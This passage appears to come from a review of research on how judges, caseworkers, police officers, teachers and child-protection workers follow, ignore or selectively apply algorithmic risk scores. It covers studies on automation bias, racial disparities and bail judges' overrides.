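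The judges' main reason for not using the tool was that they didn't need it. They already had settled habits. Some ordered a report in every case that went to trial, some only in serious cases, and some almost never. In the two most populous counties, a report mostly contained information that a judge could get by talking to the defendant. Other judges didn't know what the tool did or where to find its advice. One didn't believe that the county had such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Another was attending an online training session while talking to Pruss, which may help explain why official training had so little effect.

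The commission had removed much of what judges might have used. Between 2017 and 2019 it received more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile and many concerned about racism. In response, it removed the most controversial parts, including a display comparing a defendant's risk with other people's. This reduced the danger that judges would treat a score as a verdict on the person, but it left them with a box containing very little information. One judge said it would be better if the form just gave the risk as high, moderate or low.

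The near-total disuse of the Pennsylvania tool is weaker support for this view than it appears. A judge who doesn't know where the advice appears hasn't considered and rejected it. The tool also advised judges only on whether to order a report, so they had no recommended sentence to reject. Most of them were not opposed to algorithms or to guidance in general. Nearly all said they complied with the state's sentencing guidelines, and a slight majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process. One enthusiast preferred the county's own, more detailed assessment. Pruss attributes the disuse mainly to how the organisations worked, an explanation close to Peeters's.

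### Keeping a distance in courts and police departments

Researchers who spend months in a workplace can compare what an organisation claims to do with what its staff do. Angèle Christin, a communication researcher at Stanford, began fieldwork in 2015 on four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France. She interviewed judges, defence lawyers, probation officers and others. Many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk scores available to them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Some doubted the tools' reliability because private companies had made them for profit. A former prosecutor told Christin that they would rather look at a defendant's actual behaviour, because the data behind the scores were controversial.

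Christin saw the same gap in newsrooms in Paris and New York, where managers had installed software that counted each article's readers. Some writers avoided looking at the numbers on principle. The resemblance suggests that judges' reluctance doesn't come only from legal training or worries about crime data. In *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (2020), she recommends comparing settings to find out what is distinctive about a particular system.

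Brayne and Christin compared a large urban police department with a midsized American criminal court. People in both places resented predictive software, which they feared would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. They resisted through foot-dragging and data obfuscation, which Pruss explains as manipulating a system's data to make it useless.

Police officers' superiors pressed them more directly to use the software, whereas the legal professionals could ignore it without consequences. Brayne and Christin link this difference to the stricter hierarchy in the police department. An official's independence may therefore depend less on confidence in her own judgement than on whether anyone will ask why she didn't follow the advice.

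Ignoring the advice is also easier to detect in the records than feeding the system useless data. If a judge ignores a score, her decisions will vary little with it. If an officer enters useless data, the records may look orderly even though the advice has become worthless. Polish counsellors did something similar when they chose answers to get the profile they wanted. Brayne and Christin conclude that predictive technology moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation, where it is harder to hold people accountable for how they use it.

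Staff in the same institution don't all use algorithmic recommendations in the same way. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that research on pretrial hearings consistently finds "organizational decoupling", in which a court adopts risk scores but its staff hold mixed opinions of them and use them to different degrees. *Judging Risk* examines inconsistent use in Virginia, whose sentencing tool others had held up as a national model. In such a court, the average adherence rate could be far from the rates of most individual judges.

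### Danish caseworkers and a prediction with no clear use

Denmark's national labour market agency has introduced a model that predicts which newly unemployed people are at risk of staying out of work for a long time. For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller (2021) asked caseworkers what they would want from such software. In autumn 2019 they held a workshop with about 35 caseworkers from various public services. They also interviewed five caseworkers from two job centres, talked to four people by telephone and spent nine hours observing.

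Caseworkers struggled to understand the prediction, and neither they nor the unemployed people could see what it was for. It also fitted poorly with how caseworkers worked. To prepare for a meeting, a caseworker gathers colleagues' notes from earlier meetings, papers from a trade union and descriptions from medical specialists, often from several computer systems. Colleagues may even have to settle among themselves whether a document counts as having arrived before a deadline. The official record attributes the decision to one caseworker, so a designer who relies on it may build a tool for a person working alone.

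The caseworkers could imagine AI being useful when it strengthened their position, for example by helping them persuade a manager that a case needed extra resources, or back up their choice of a placement programme when talking to the unemployed person. A caseworker who used a prediction this way would already have made up her mind. But most of the evidence from the workshop concerns what caseworkers wanted, and nine hours of observation can't establish how often they would do this.

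### What staff object to

Frontline staff have to meet the people whose cases they decide. A social worker can tell a mother that the school has reported ten absences and ask what happened. She can't have the same conversation about a risk score of 17, because she doesn't know which facts produced it and the mother can't answer it. The Danish caseworkers had a similar problem with a prediction that made no sense to the unemployed person they were meeting.

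Many staff also think that software misses the context. One practitioner told Snow that the tool could show her a child's attendance but not the reasons for it. Another looked for things that she thought a database wouldn't contain, such as whether the electricity was on, whether there was food in the fridge and whether the carpet was sticky. She was partly mistaken, since both machine-learning tools drew on written case notes, but they could use such details only if somebody had written them down.

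About half of the Pennsylvania judges Pruss interviewed objected that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity. They wanted to know whether the person had a job, used drugs or was becoming more violent. A formerly imprisoned person who advised Pruss on her questions had raised the same worry before the interviews began, so the objection isn't just judges protecting their own role.

Staff may also have to answer for mistakes that they didn't make. One social worker went to a school to discuss a child whom the tool had flagged as high risk, only to learn that the child had died and the tool's data was out of date. After an experience like that, avoiding the tool is a way to avoid further embarrassment.

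The same fear can make software attractive. Another practitioner in Snow's study liked having information on the screen because colleagues in other services, who gave her information by telephone, could later deny having said it. Whether an official relies on the tool or avoids it to protect herself may depend on whose mistakes have caused her trouble.

Some objections are about practical problems that the designers overlooked and that more accurate predictions would not solve. In Pennsylvania a pre-sentence report can take 60 days or longer. If a judge followed the advice to order one for a low-risk defendant facing a short sentence, that person might spend more time in jail waiting for the report. One judge refused to keep anybody there for another eight weeks just because a computer program recommended a report. Probation officers feared they would get more requests than they could handle,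 because the state had given them no extra staff to write the reports.

### How far to believe what officials say about themselves

Much of this evidence comes from officials' descriptions of their own behaviour, and they have reasons to describe it as independent. A practitioner in Snow's study said that she and her colleagues had orders not to base a decision solely on the tool, so admitting that she deferred to it would have meant admitting that she disobeyed orders.

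Another practitioner told Snow that even five warning flags, or none, wouldn't guide her decision. Later in the interview she considered a hypothetical case in which the tool had raised five flags about a child, although her own dealings with the child had given her no cause for concern. She said she would investigate immediately because five flags were very significant. Snow counted this as the only instance of deference she found, but allowed that it may have been ordinary caution, since few social workers would want to ignore a warning about a child. A practitioner closing a worrying case because the score was low would be clearer evidence of deference, but Snow found no one who did this.

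The Pennsylvania judges' accounts of themselves were not very reliable either. Nine of the 15 said, unprompted, that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine thought this applied to them. Seven said their own sentencing was better than other judges'. The judges' claim to have ignored the tool is believable mainly because the commission's figures support it, and most interview studies have no such figures.

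Software can also influence an official who ignores its score, or thinks she does. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes a police officer, Camelia, who judged from the information on her screen that a young boy was a pickpocket. It argues that a "suspect" label makes officers more alert to the person, even when they know that police databases are full of errors. Officers do doubt what they see on a screen, but an officer may already have stopped someone before she starts to doubt the label.

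The screening worker who reread a file because of a score of 20 shows how this could happen in an office. Suppose she has decided to close the cases of 200 families, and the software gives half of the cases a high score. In each half, ten files contain an old report of violence that she overlooked. She rereads the 100 high-scoring files, finds the ten old reports and refers those families for investigation. She closes the other 190 cases, including the ten low-scoring ones with the same history.

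The software determined which ten families the worker investigated and which ten she missed, even though she could truthfully say that she had based every decision on the facts in the file. She would also appear to be using her own judgement, because the log would show that she overrode 90 of the 100 high scores. A trial that displayed the scores at random could detect the software's influence, provided that the researcher also compared which files the worker reopened.

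## The view that officials follow advice selectively

Officials who keep their own judgement may still apply it unevenly. Suppose a fraud model gives high scores to 100 honest applicants with Dutch surnames and 100 with foreign surnames. If clerks correct 60 of the mistakes about applicants with Dutch surnames but only 40 of those about applicants with foreign surnames, they wrongly refer 40 people from the first group and 60 from the second. The model made the same number of mistakes about each group, so the inequality comes entirely from the clerks' review.

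If selective adherence of this kind is common, human review will work worst where the software's errors match officials' existing prejudices. Advice can convince an official because it fits a belief about the case itself, such as a hunch that the rent is too high, or a belief about a group the applicant belongs to. Most experiments have tested only one of these two kinds of belief.

### Three teachers and a low score

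Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked Dutch participants to imagine that they sat on the board of a secondary school. The school had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. Parents and other volunteers sit on such boards in the Netherlands, so the task was plausible for ordinary citizens. The scenario was based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record.

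Participants saw a personnel officer's short evaluation of each teacher and a score that predicted her future performance on a scale from 1 to 10. The evaluation was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. The scores were 4, 6 and 8, and the instructions claimed that such scores were 95 percent accurate. The teacher with the 4 never had the negative evaluation, so following the score meant dismissing a teacher whom the personnel officer had rated above at least one colleague.

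About half of the participants, chosen at random, read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. The researchers counted a participant as following the advice if she dismissed the teacher who scored 4.

The experiment included 605 citizens in February 2020 and another 904 in March. A repeat in February 2021 included 1,345 civil servants. From March 2020, the low-scoring teacher's surname also varied. Some participants saw a typical Dutch name and others saw El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. The comparison of surnames includes only participants of Dutch descent.

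| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Citizens, February 2020 | Citizens, March 2020 | Civil servants, February 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score came from an algorithm | 11.5% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Score came from human experts | 11.9% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Teacher had a Dutch surname | – | 8.6% | 8.3% |
| Teacher had a Moroccan surname | – | 12.3% | 5.0% |

### Does it matter who gives the advice?

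Citizens followed the score about equally often whether they thought it came from an algorithm or from experts. This comparison is imprecise because few people followed the score. In the February 2020 experiment, the 95 percent confidence interval is consistent with a rate of about 7 to 18 percent for the algorithm, compared with 11.9 percent for the experts. Pooling the two groups of citizens narrows the range to roughly 8 to 15 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the experts. A strong preference for algorithms is therefore unlikely, but the experiments could easily have missed a difference of three or four percentage points.

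The civil servants' odds of following the algorithm were about half their odds of following the experts (odds ratio 0.54), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = .006). They took part weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government, and a third of them mentioned it when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 percent followed the algorithm and 8.8 percent the experts, a difference that chance could easily explain. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that the scandal made civil servants wary, rather than a lasting distrust of software. That is plausible, but this smaller group also followed the algorithm less often than the experts, and it is too small to rule out a real difference.

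Comparing sources does not measure whether people follow advice too much. If half the participants had dismissed a well-regarded teacher because of a score, equally often for both sources, the experiment would still have found "no automation bias". The low rate of adherence is better evidence against automatic deference than the comparison. More than three-quarters of participants in every group dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

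Even the low rate is hard to interpret, because no group made the choice without seeing scores. Between 6 and 11 percent of participants dismissed the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of them may have chosen carelessly or for reasons of their own. The same is presumably true of some who dismissed the teacher with the 4, so even fewer people may have acted on the score than the table suggests.

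The decision about the invented school also had no right answer. A participant who believed that the scores were 95 percent accurate had a good reason to follow them, and by that standard the great majority relied on the advice too little. Automation bias includes a failure to look for contrary information, but these participants didn't have to look for any, because the written evaluation was right beside the score. A clerk with forty files waiting has to open the bank statements to find out whether they contradict the recommendation on the screen.

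### Harsh and lenient mistakes

In a more recent experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a suggested mark that was certainly wrong. The mark was for a student's exercise with five answers, and a list stated whether each answer was correct. The suggestion was always 5 out of 10, which was too harsh for teachers whose student had four answers right (a fair mark was 8) and too lenient for those whose student had one right (a fair mark was 2). The researchers also randomly varied whether the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grader.

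They measured the distance between each teacher's final mark and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be off by 3 points.

| Suggested mark | Average error when a colleague suggested it | Average error when an AI suggested it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought an AI had given it. The difference is 0.20 points in the raw averages and 0.30 after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, subject and county. The reported increase of 22 percent comes from the adjusted figure. For lenient marks, Goulas and colleagues detected no difference between the sources.

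The effect of the AI label is small compared with the errors that remained under either label. Even with a list of the right and wrong answers, teachers were still about 1.4 points away from the fair mark, on average, when a colleague's suggested mark was too harsh. Comparing sources does not measure this overall reliance on suggestions. But no group marked the same exercise without a suggestion, so some of the error may come from teachers who disagreed with the researchers about what mark was fair.

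The Dutch advice was also harsh, since it counted against a teacher with a decent evaluation, yet citizens showed no preference for the algorithm. One likely reason the results differ is the kind of decision. A Greek teacher could raise a mark to 7 instead of 8, while a Dutch participant had to dismiss somebody. A slight tendency to follow the algorithm could change the average mark without changing many dismissals. The Greek teachers may also have been more used to such tools, as 48 percent used generative AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. The extra deference to harsh AI marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between these groups and other teachers are uncertain.

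It is less clear why the teachers accepted harsh marks from an AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a belief that the AI was competent. But the teachers rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both situations, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice. Another possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that people expect software to be strict and therefore find a strict mark from it more believable. This would be a kind of selective adherence based on beliefs about the software instead of the student.

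### A Moroccan surname

The main evidence for selective adherence in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's work depends on very few people. In the March 2020 experiment, 47 of 383 participants (12.3 percent) dismissed the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan surname, and 35 of 409 (8.6 percent) did so when she had a Dutch one.

The result is significant at the usual 5 percent level only in a one-sided test (p = .042), which considers only differences in the direction the researchers predicted. They registered the prediction beforehand, so the one-sided test is legitimate, but a test for a difference in either direction gives p = .083. If two of the 47 had chosen another teacher, the result would not have been significant even in the one-sided test.

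Almost the whole gap comes from participants who thought human experts had produced the score. Their rate was 12.9 percent for the Moroccan surname and 6.2 percent for the Dutch one, compared with 11.6 and 10.6 percent among participants who thought an algorithm had produced it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report that the two gaps do not differ significantly (p = .147) and conclude that selective adherence occurs with both sources. But with so few people in each group, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the gap exists in both. The experiment gives some evidence that people accept a bad evaluation more readily when it concerns a minority teacher, but very little evidence that they do so when the evaluation comes from an algorithm. It doesn't support the researchers' further prediction that an algorithm's apparent neutrality would make the bias worse.

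The design also leaves open whether participants were responding to the advice. Only the teacher with the lowest score had the Moroccan surname. Participants who were more willing to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch colleague would have produced the same result even if they had ignored the scores. To separate the two explanations, the researchers could have given the Moroccan surname to a teacher with an 8 in some versions. If the surname made participants more likely to dismiss her too, the problem would be ordinary discrimination rather than selective use of advice.

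The true effect may be larger than the measured one, because survey respondents tend to hide attitudes that others would disapprove of. Many survey experiments have failed to find discrimination for that reason. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc therefore regard their experiment as a hard test, in which even a modest gap is notable.

### Risk scores for Black and white defendants

Stronger evidence that the advice itself matters comes from the United States. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates. As in the Dutch experiments, some participants saw an algorithm's prediction, but here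 the others saw the same profiles without any prediction.

The algorithm used the defendant's age, type of offence, previous failures to appear, and numbers of arrests and convictions. It did not use race, but the profiles stated it. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated the score's influence as

I = (t − c) / (r − c)

where c is the average estimate of people who did not see the score, t is the average of people who did, and r is the score itself. The measure works like the weight of advice, but it compares two groups of people and doesn't require anyone to give a first answer. It has a similar weakness when the score is very close to the unaided estimate, so Green and Chen left out the 112 defendants for whom the two were less than 5 points apart.

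When the score was higher than participants' unaided estimates, it influenced them 25.9 percent more strongly if the defendant was Black. For example, if a score 20 points higher raised estimates by 10 points for a white defendant, it would raise them by about 12.6 points for a Black defendant. Participants were also 36.4 percent more likely to estimate a risk above the score when the defendant was Black.

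This design avoids the problem with the Moroccan surname because it also measures how people judged each defendant without a score. A general tendency to see Black defendants as dangerous would raise those estimates too, while the influence measure captures what the score added. But the profiles described real people, so Black and white defendants may have differed in their criminal records as well as their race, whereas the Dutch researchers changed only a name.

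The participants were also laypeople making predictions, and nobody's liberty was at stake. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the summary of a NeurIPS talk on joint work with Green, describes additional bias in experiments on pretrial release and lending. Participants who saw risk assessments also became more averse to risk. This matters for interpreting selective adherence, because an official who becomes more cautious in general may do the most harm to whichever group she already considers risky.

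Evidence from real judges is less clear than researchers' summaries suggest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Stevenson's Kentucky study for the finding that judges overrode low scores more often for Black defendants, while Green and Chen cite it for the finding that risk assessments had no effect on racial disparities. Both findings can be true if judges were already harsher toward Black defendants, to a similar degree, before they had to consider the scores.

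### Why the civil servants reversed the pattern

Dutch civil servants did the opposite of the citizens. They dismissed the low-scoring teacher in 5.0 percent of cases when she had a Moroccan surname and in 8.3 percent when she had a Dutch one. This result (two-sided p = .020) is statistically stronger than the citizens', and it appeared for both sources of advice.

Professional training is one possible explanation, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt it because other studies have found discrimination among highly trained officials. They think the childcare scandal taught civil servants to notice ethnic profiling, at least for a while. They also acknowledge that participants may have wanted to look unprejudiced. The survey went out through a panel linked to the government, and one of the three teachers had a Moroccan surname, so many participants could have guessed what the researchers were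 studying.

If civil servants had learned from the scandal, they should also have treated minority applicants more carefully in their daily work. If they were only managing the impression they made, the change would disappear when nobody was studying them. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because it has no data on the same people before the scandal or on their real decisions.

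The sample was not typical of the civil service either. Participants were 55 years old on average, fewer than three in ten were women, and 59 percent of those invited did not respond. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no sign that age, sex or education changed the effect of the advice's source. Repeating the study later with civil servants could show whether the reversal lasted, particularly if the researchers also gave the Moroccan surname to high-scoring teachers.

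### Police officers and their hunches

Officials can also follow advice selectively when no stereotype about a person is involved. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three invented incidents: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each one, the suspects had fled and the officer had to choose between two places to wait for them. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two places.

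Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed police officers to find out which place most would choose. The officers said that cash-machine robbers almost always leave by motorway in a fast car, so the intuitive choice was to wait near the motorway entrance rather than block the road to the next town. In the two-by-two design, the system recommended one of these two places, with or without a one-sentence reason.

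| Average trust in the recommendation (1 to 7) | No explanation | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It conflicted with professional intuition | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| It matched professional intuition | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted a recommendation more if it matched their intuition, by about 0.4 points on the 7-point scale. Explanations had no statistically significant effect, but they may still be useful. The confidence interval runs from a 0.13-point loss of trust to a 0.40-point gain, so an effect as large as that of matching intuition remains possible. The explanations were also very short, and an officer who already associated robbers with motorways may have learned little from reading that robbers often use them.

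Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already think. They measured trust directly, but their evidence that officers follow such advice is indirect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were somewhat more likely to follow it (p = .045). By the researchers' equation, however, the extra trust officers placed in recommendations that matched their intuition would raise the chance of following them only from about 57 to 59 percent. The researchers did not report how often officers followed matching and conflicting recommendations.

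Even a large difference between those two rates would be ambiguous, because an officer who would have waited by the motorway anyway counts as following a recommendation to wait there. A further group of officers chose a place without any recommendation, but Selten and colleagues left that group out because it didn't bear on their hypotheses. Comparing it with the others would show whether matching advice makes officers more likely to choose the intuitive place, and how many abandon that place when the system recommends the other.

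The finding about trust is still useful to an agency that hopes to correct its officers' habits with software. If officers find surprising advice the least believable, the software will influence them least in the cases where they might learn something from it.

### One mechanism or two?

It can be perfectly rational to trust advice more when it confirms an earlier opinion. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the robbers will take the motorway, and the software is right 70 percent of the time. A recommendation of the motorway then has about an 84 percent chance of being right, compared with 50 percent for a recommendation of the other road.

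The calculation assumes that the officer and the software rely on different information. In the robbery scenario they did not, because the officers already knew the system's reason for recommending the motorway. Agreement adds much less in that case. Radiologists also seem to overlook shared information. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists treated AI predictions as independent of their own information and also gave the predictions too little weight. A person can therefore be too impressed by agreement and too ready to dismiss disagreement without holding a stereotype about anyone.

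A stereotype can work through the same arithmetic. Imagine a clerk who thinks that 10 percent of Dutch-named applicants and 20 percent of foreign-named ones commit fraud. In both groups, a high score is three times as common among fraudsters as among honest applicants. After seeing a high score, she should estimate the risk at 25 percent for a Dutch-named applicant and 43 percent for a foreign-named one. If she refers everyone above 30 percent, she follows the score for the foreign-named applicant and overrides it for the Dutch-named one. She has handled the score consistently, and the unequal treatment comes from her prior beliefs about the two groups.

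On this account, officials who follow advice because it confirms a hunch and officials who follow it because it fits an ethnic stereotype are doing the same thing, starting from different beliefs. The results from Green and Chen are harder to explain this way. Green and Chen measured a score's influence against the estimates that people made without one, so a higher starting estimate for Black defendants should not by itself make the score more influential. Yet warnings about Black defendants still moved people's estimates further. A single mechanism could still explain this if people hold some estimates less firmly than others. For example, participants might put two defendants' risk at 40 percent but find it easier to believe that the Black defendant's real risk is 60 percent. To test this, researchers would need to ask people how sure they are, as well as what they predict.

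The evidence from Dutch civil servants is a better reason to think that something else is involved. Officials may know that they should not treat a Moroccan surname as a warning, and some may correct for it or overcorrect. A police officer has no similar reason to suppress a hunch about motorways, because colleagues would regard it as experience. So both beliefs may well make advice convincing in the same way, while officials' efforts to control that influence differ. This is the most reasonable reading of the evidence, but no experiment described here tested both beliefs on the same people.

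In such an experiment, officials would first decide each case and state their confidence, with the applicant's surname varied at random. They would then see a high or low score and decide again. If officials with the same first decision and confidence responded equally to the score whatever the surname, the stereotype would be affecting the final decision through their initial judgement. If they still accepted warnings about foreign-named applicants more readily, stereotyping would also be affecting how they used the advice.

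An agency's response should depend on why its clerks follow advice selectively. Hiding surnames until the clerk has decided could prevent a stereotype from shaping her decision, provided that nothing else in the file reveals the applicant's background. It would not help with a clerk who thinks the rent looks too high and believes the score because it matches her view. Requiring her to write down, before she sees the score, what evidence would change her mind might be more useful.

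## Whether overrides make decisions better

A clerk who overrides a fraud score may have learned something the software doesn't take into account, for example that the applicant's adult son has moved out. She may also be reacting to a surname, or to a fraud case her colleagues discussed at lunch. The log shows the same override either way. Defenders of officials' discretion expect overrides to add missing information, while critics expect them to bring back the human errors and prejudices that the software was supposed to reduce.

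Overrides improve some decisions and worsen others, so the practical question is which effect is larger, and for which officials. To answer it, researchers have to compare what happened when an official overrode the advice with what would have happened if she had followed it, which they can rarely observe.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Suppose a bail judge decides 100 cases and releases 80 defendants. An algorithm would also have released 80, but not exactly the same people.

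| Defendants | Number | Missed court or arrested again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Released by the judge, and the algorithm agreed | 70 | 8 |
| Released by the judge against the algorithm's advice | 10 | 4 |
| Jailed by the judge against the algorithm's advice | 10 | Unknown |
| Jailed by the judge, and the algorithm agreed | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 12 misbehaved, or 15 percent. Under the algorithm's recommendations, 80 people would also have been released, and the number misbehaving would have been 8 plus however many of the ten people in the third group misbehaved. That gives a rate between 10 and 22.5 percent. The judge's overrides reduced misconduct if more than 4 of those ten would have misbehaved, and increased it if fewer than 4 would have. Nobody can find out how many would have, because the ten were in jail.

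This is the problem of selective labels. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from released defendants with the same scores, but only by assuming that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score, which is what they want to find out. If a fifth of the released defendants misbehaved, a researcher might assume that two of the ten jailed defendants would have done so too, and conclude that the algorithm was better. But the judge may have jailed those ten because their files mentioned threats against a witness, which were not factored into the score.

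### How other judges' decisions fill the gap

Researchers can avoid much of the problem when a court assigns cases to judges almost at random. Each judge then receives a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge's cases show what would have happened to people a stricter judge jailed.

Suppose a judge releases everybody with a risk score of 3 or less, and 14 percent of them misbehave. Her low-scoring defendants are, on average, like those of every other judge in the court. So if an algorithm released everybody in the court with a score of 3 or less, about 14 percent of them should misbehave too.

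Few judges release everyone in such a group, so researchers extend the trend across judges. If judges who release 80 percent of low-scoring defendants see 12 percent misconduct, and those who release 90 percent see 13 percent, a straight line through these points reaches 14 percent at full release. Repeating this for other cut-off scores gives an estimate of the misconduct rate under the algorithm at many release rates.

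The researchers can then compare each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at the same release rate. Matching the release rates matters because a judge may override the software just to be more lenient. If she releases more people but ranks their risk exactly as the algorithm does, the two misconduct rates will be equal. She can do better or worse than the algorithm only if she ranks defendants' risk differently.

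### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who also studied bail judges before elections, used this method in an earlier working paper. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The court ran day and night and judges rotated through shifts, so the assignment of judges was nearly random among defendants arrested at the same time and place.

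Judges received a report that scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on two risks, missing court and being arrested again. The software recommended detention for the roughly 16 percent of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The law allowed them to consider only facts that bore on the risk of misconduct before trial.

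The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. These overrides made decisions worse on average. At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or about 300 additional offences a year.

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Sixty-nine percent of the judges would have had less misconduct by releasing the same number of defendants at random. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90–10 split in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

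The comparison with the algorithm is more certain than the comparison with a lottery. Allowing for sampling error, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be as low as about 78 percent, while the share who did worse than a lottery could be from about 42 to 97 percent.

The judges' overall figures show why this second estimate is fragile. They released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released misbehaved, which is about 13 out of every 100 defendants. The researchers estimate that 14.7 out of 100 would have misbehaved if the judges had released everybody. On that estimate, jailing 17 people prevented only one or two from misbehaving, a rate of roughly 9 percent, which is lower than the rate among the released defendants. But the estimate of 14.7 could easily be 2 points too low. In that case, about a fifth of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved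 if released, and the judges would have done somewhat better than choosing at random.

The method also depends on the extended trend lines. Without them, the researchers had to rely on the most extreme assumptions about jailed defendants, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent. Several other ways of extending the trends gave similar results. Counting only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests also gave similar results, which makes it unlikely that the judges were just concentrating on the most serious risks.

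Luck doesn't explain the differences among judges either. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose misconduct rate was 1 point above the algorithm's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half.

### What set the better judges apart

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did for defendants with similar scores. The two groups didn't differ reliably in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. The only clear difference was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

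Angelova and colleagues trained one model to imitate the better judges' decisions and another to imitate the weaker judges', using only information available to the original algorithm. The two models performed almost identically. The better judges had lower misconduct rates than their model, while the weaker judges had higher rates than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came mainly from how they used information that the algorithm lacked, and the weaker judges would have done better without that information.

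Some of this information was in the report. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They paid less attention to warnings from court staff, such as a note that the defendant threatened somebody's safety, although these warnings did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also became harsher after hearing the case of someone arrested for a violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rates hardly changed. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. This suggests that some overrides bring back prejudice as well as error.

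Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race. About a third of all judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm in release rates among defendants equally likely to misbehave. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also more likely to be fairer by this measure.

These findings would be difficult to turn into a rule about which judges to trust. Estimates for individual judges are imprecise, so the researchers counted a judge as weaker if there was at least a 90 percent probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and put everyone else in the better group. Some of the "better" judges probably did worse than the algorithm too. A court that let only the top six judges override the algorithm freely would probably pick several wrong ones.

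The better judges' results may also reflect the release conditions they set rather than better predictions. These judges relied less on money bail and were more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, supervision, or no contact with a victim. If such conditions change how people behave, they would account for part of the lower misconduct by helping or restraining defendants after release. The researchers' measure can't separate that effect from skill at identifying the safest defendants.

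### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

The judges were overriding software that worked as designed. A technical fault in Allegheny County's child-protection tool let researchers see what officials do when the software malfunctions.

Workers on the county's hotline decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. Since August 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on public records about the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reaches 18, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

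The county later discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the software could score a family with several earlier reports as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those on the workers' screens. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

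Workers investigated 66 percent of the calls that carried the mandatory label. When the label was wrong, they still investigated 57 percent, though they may have had other reasons to investigate some of those families.

Workers did better when the software underestimated the risk. For calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent if the score should have been higher and about 30 percent otherwise. They investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

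Workers didn't show the same skill with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Fear of blame is one possible explanation, since a worker who rejects a high score has to take responsibility for closing the call.

Besides their intuition, these workers had the caller's account, and they could open the county's records to see the family's true history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed, so De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start work after its introduction would catch as many errors. The screen didn't list the facts behind a score. Such a list might have exposed the false zeros, but workers who saw it might also have felt no need to open the original records.

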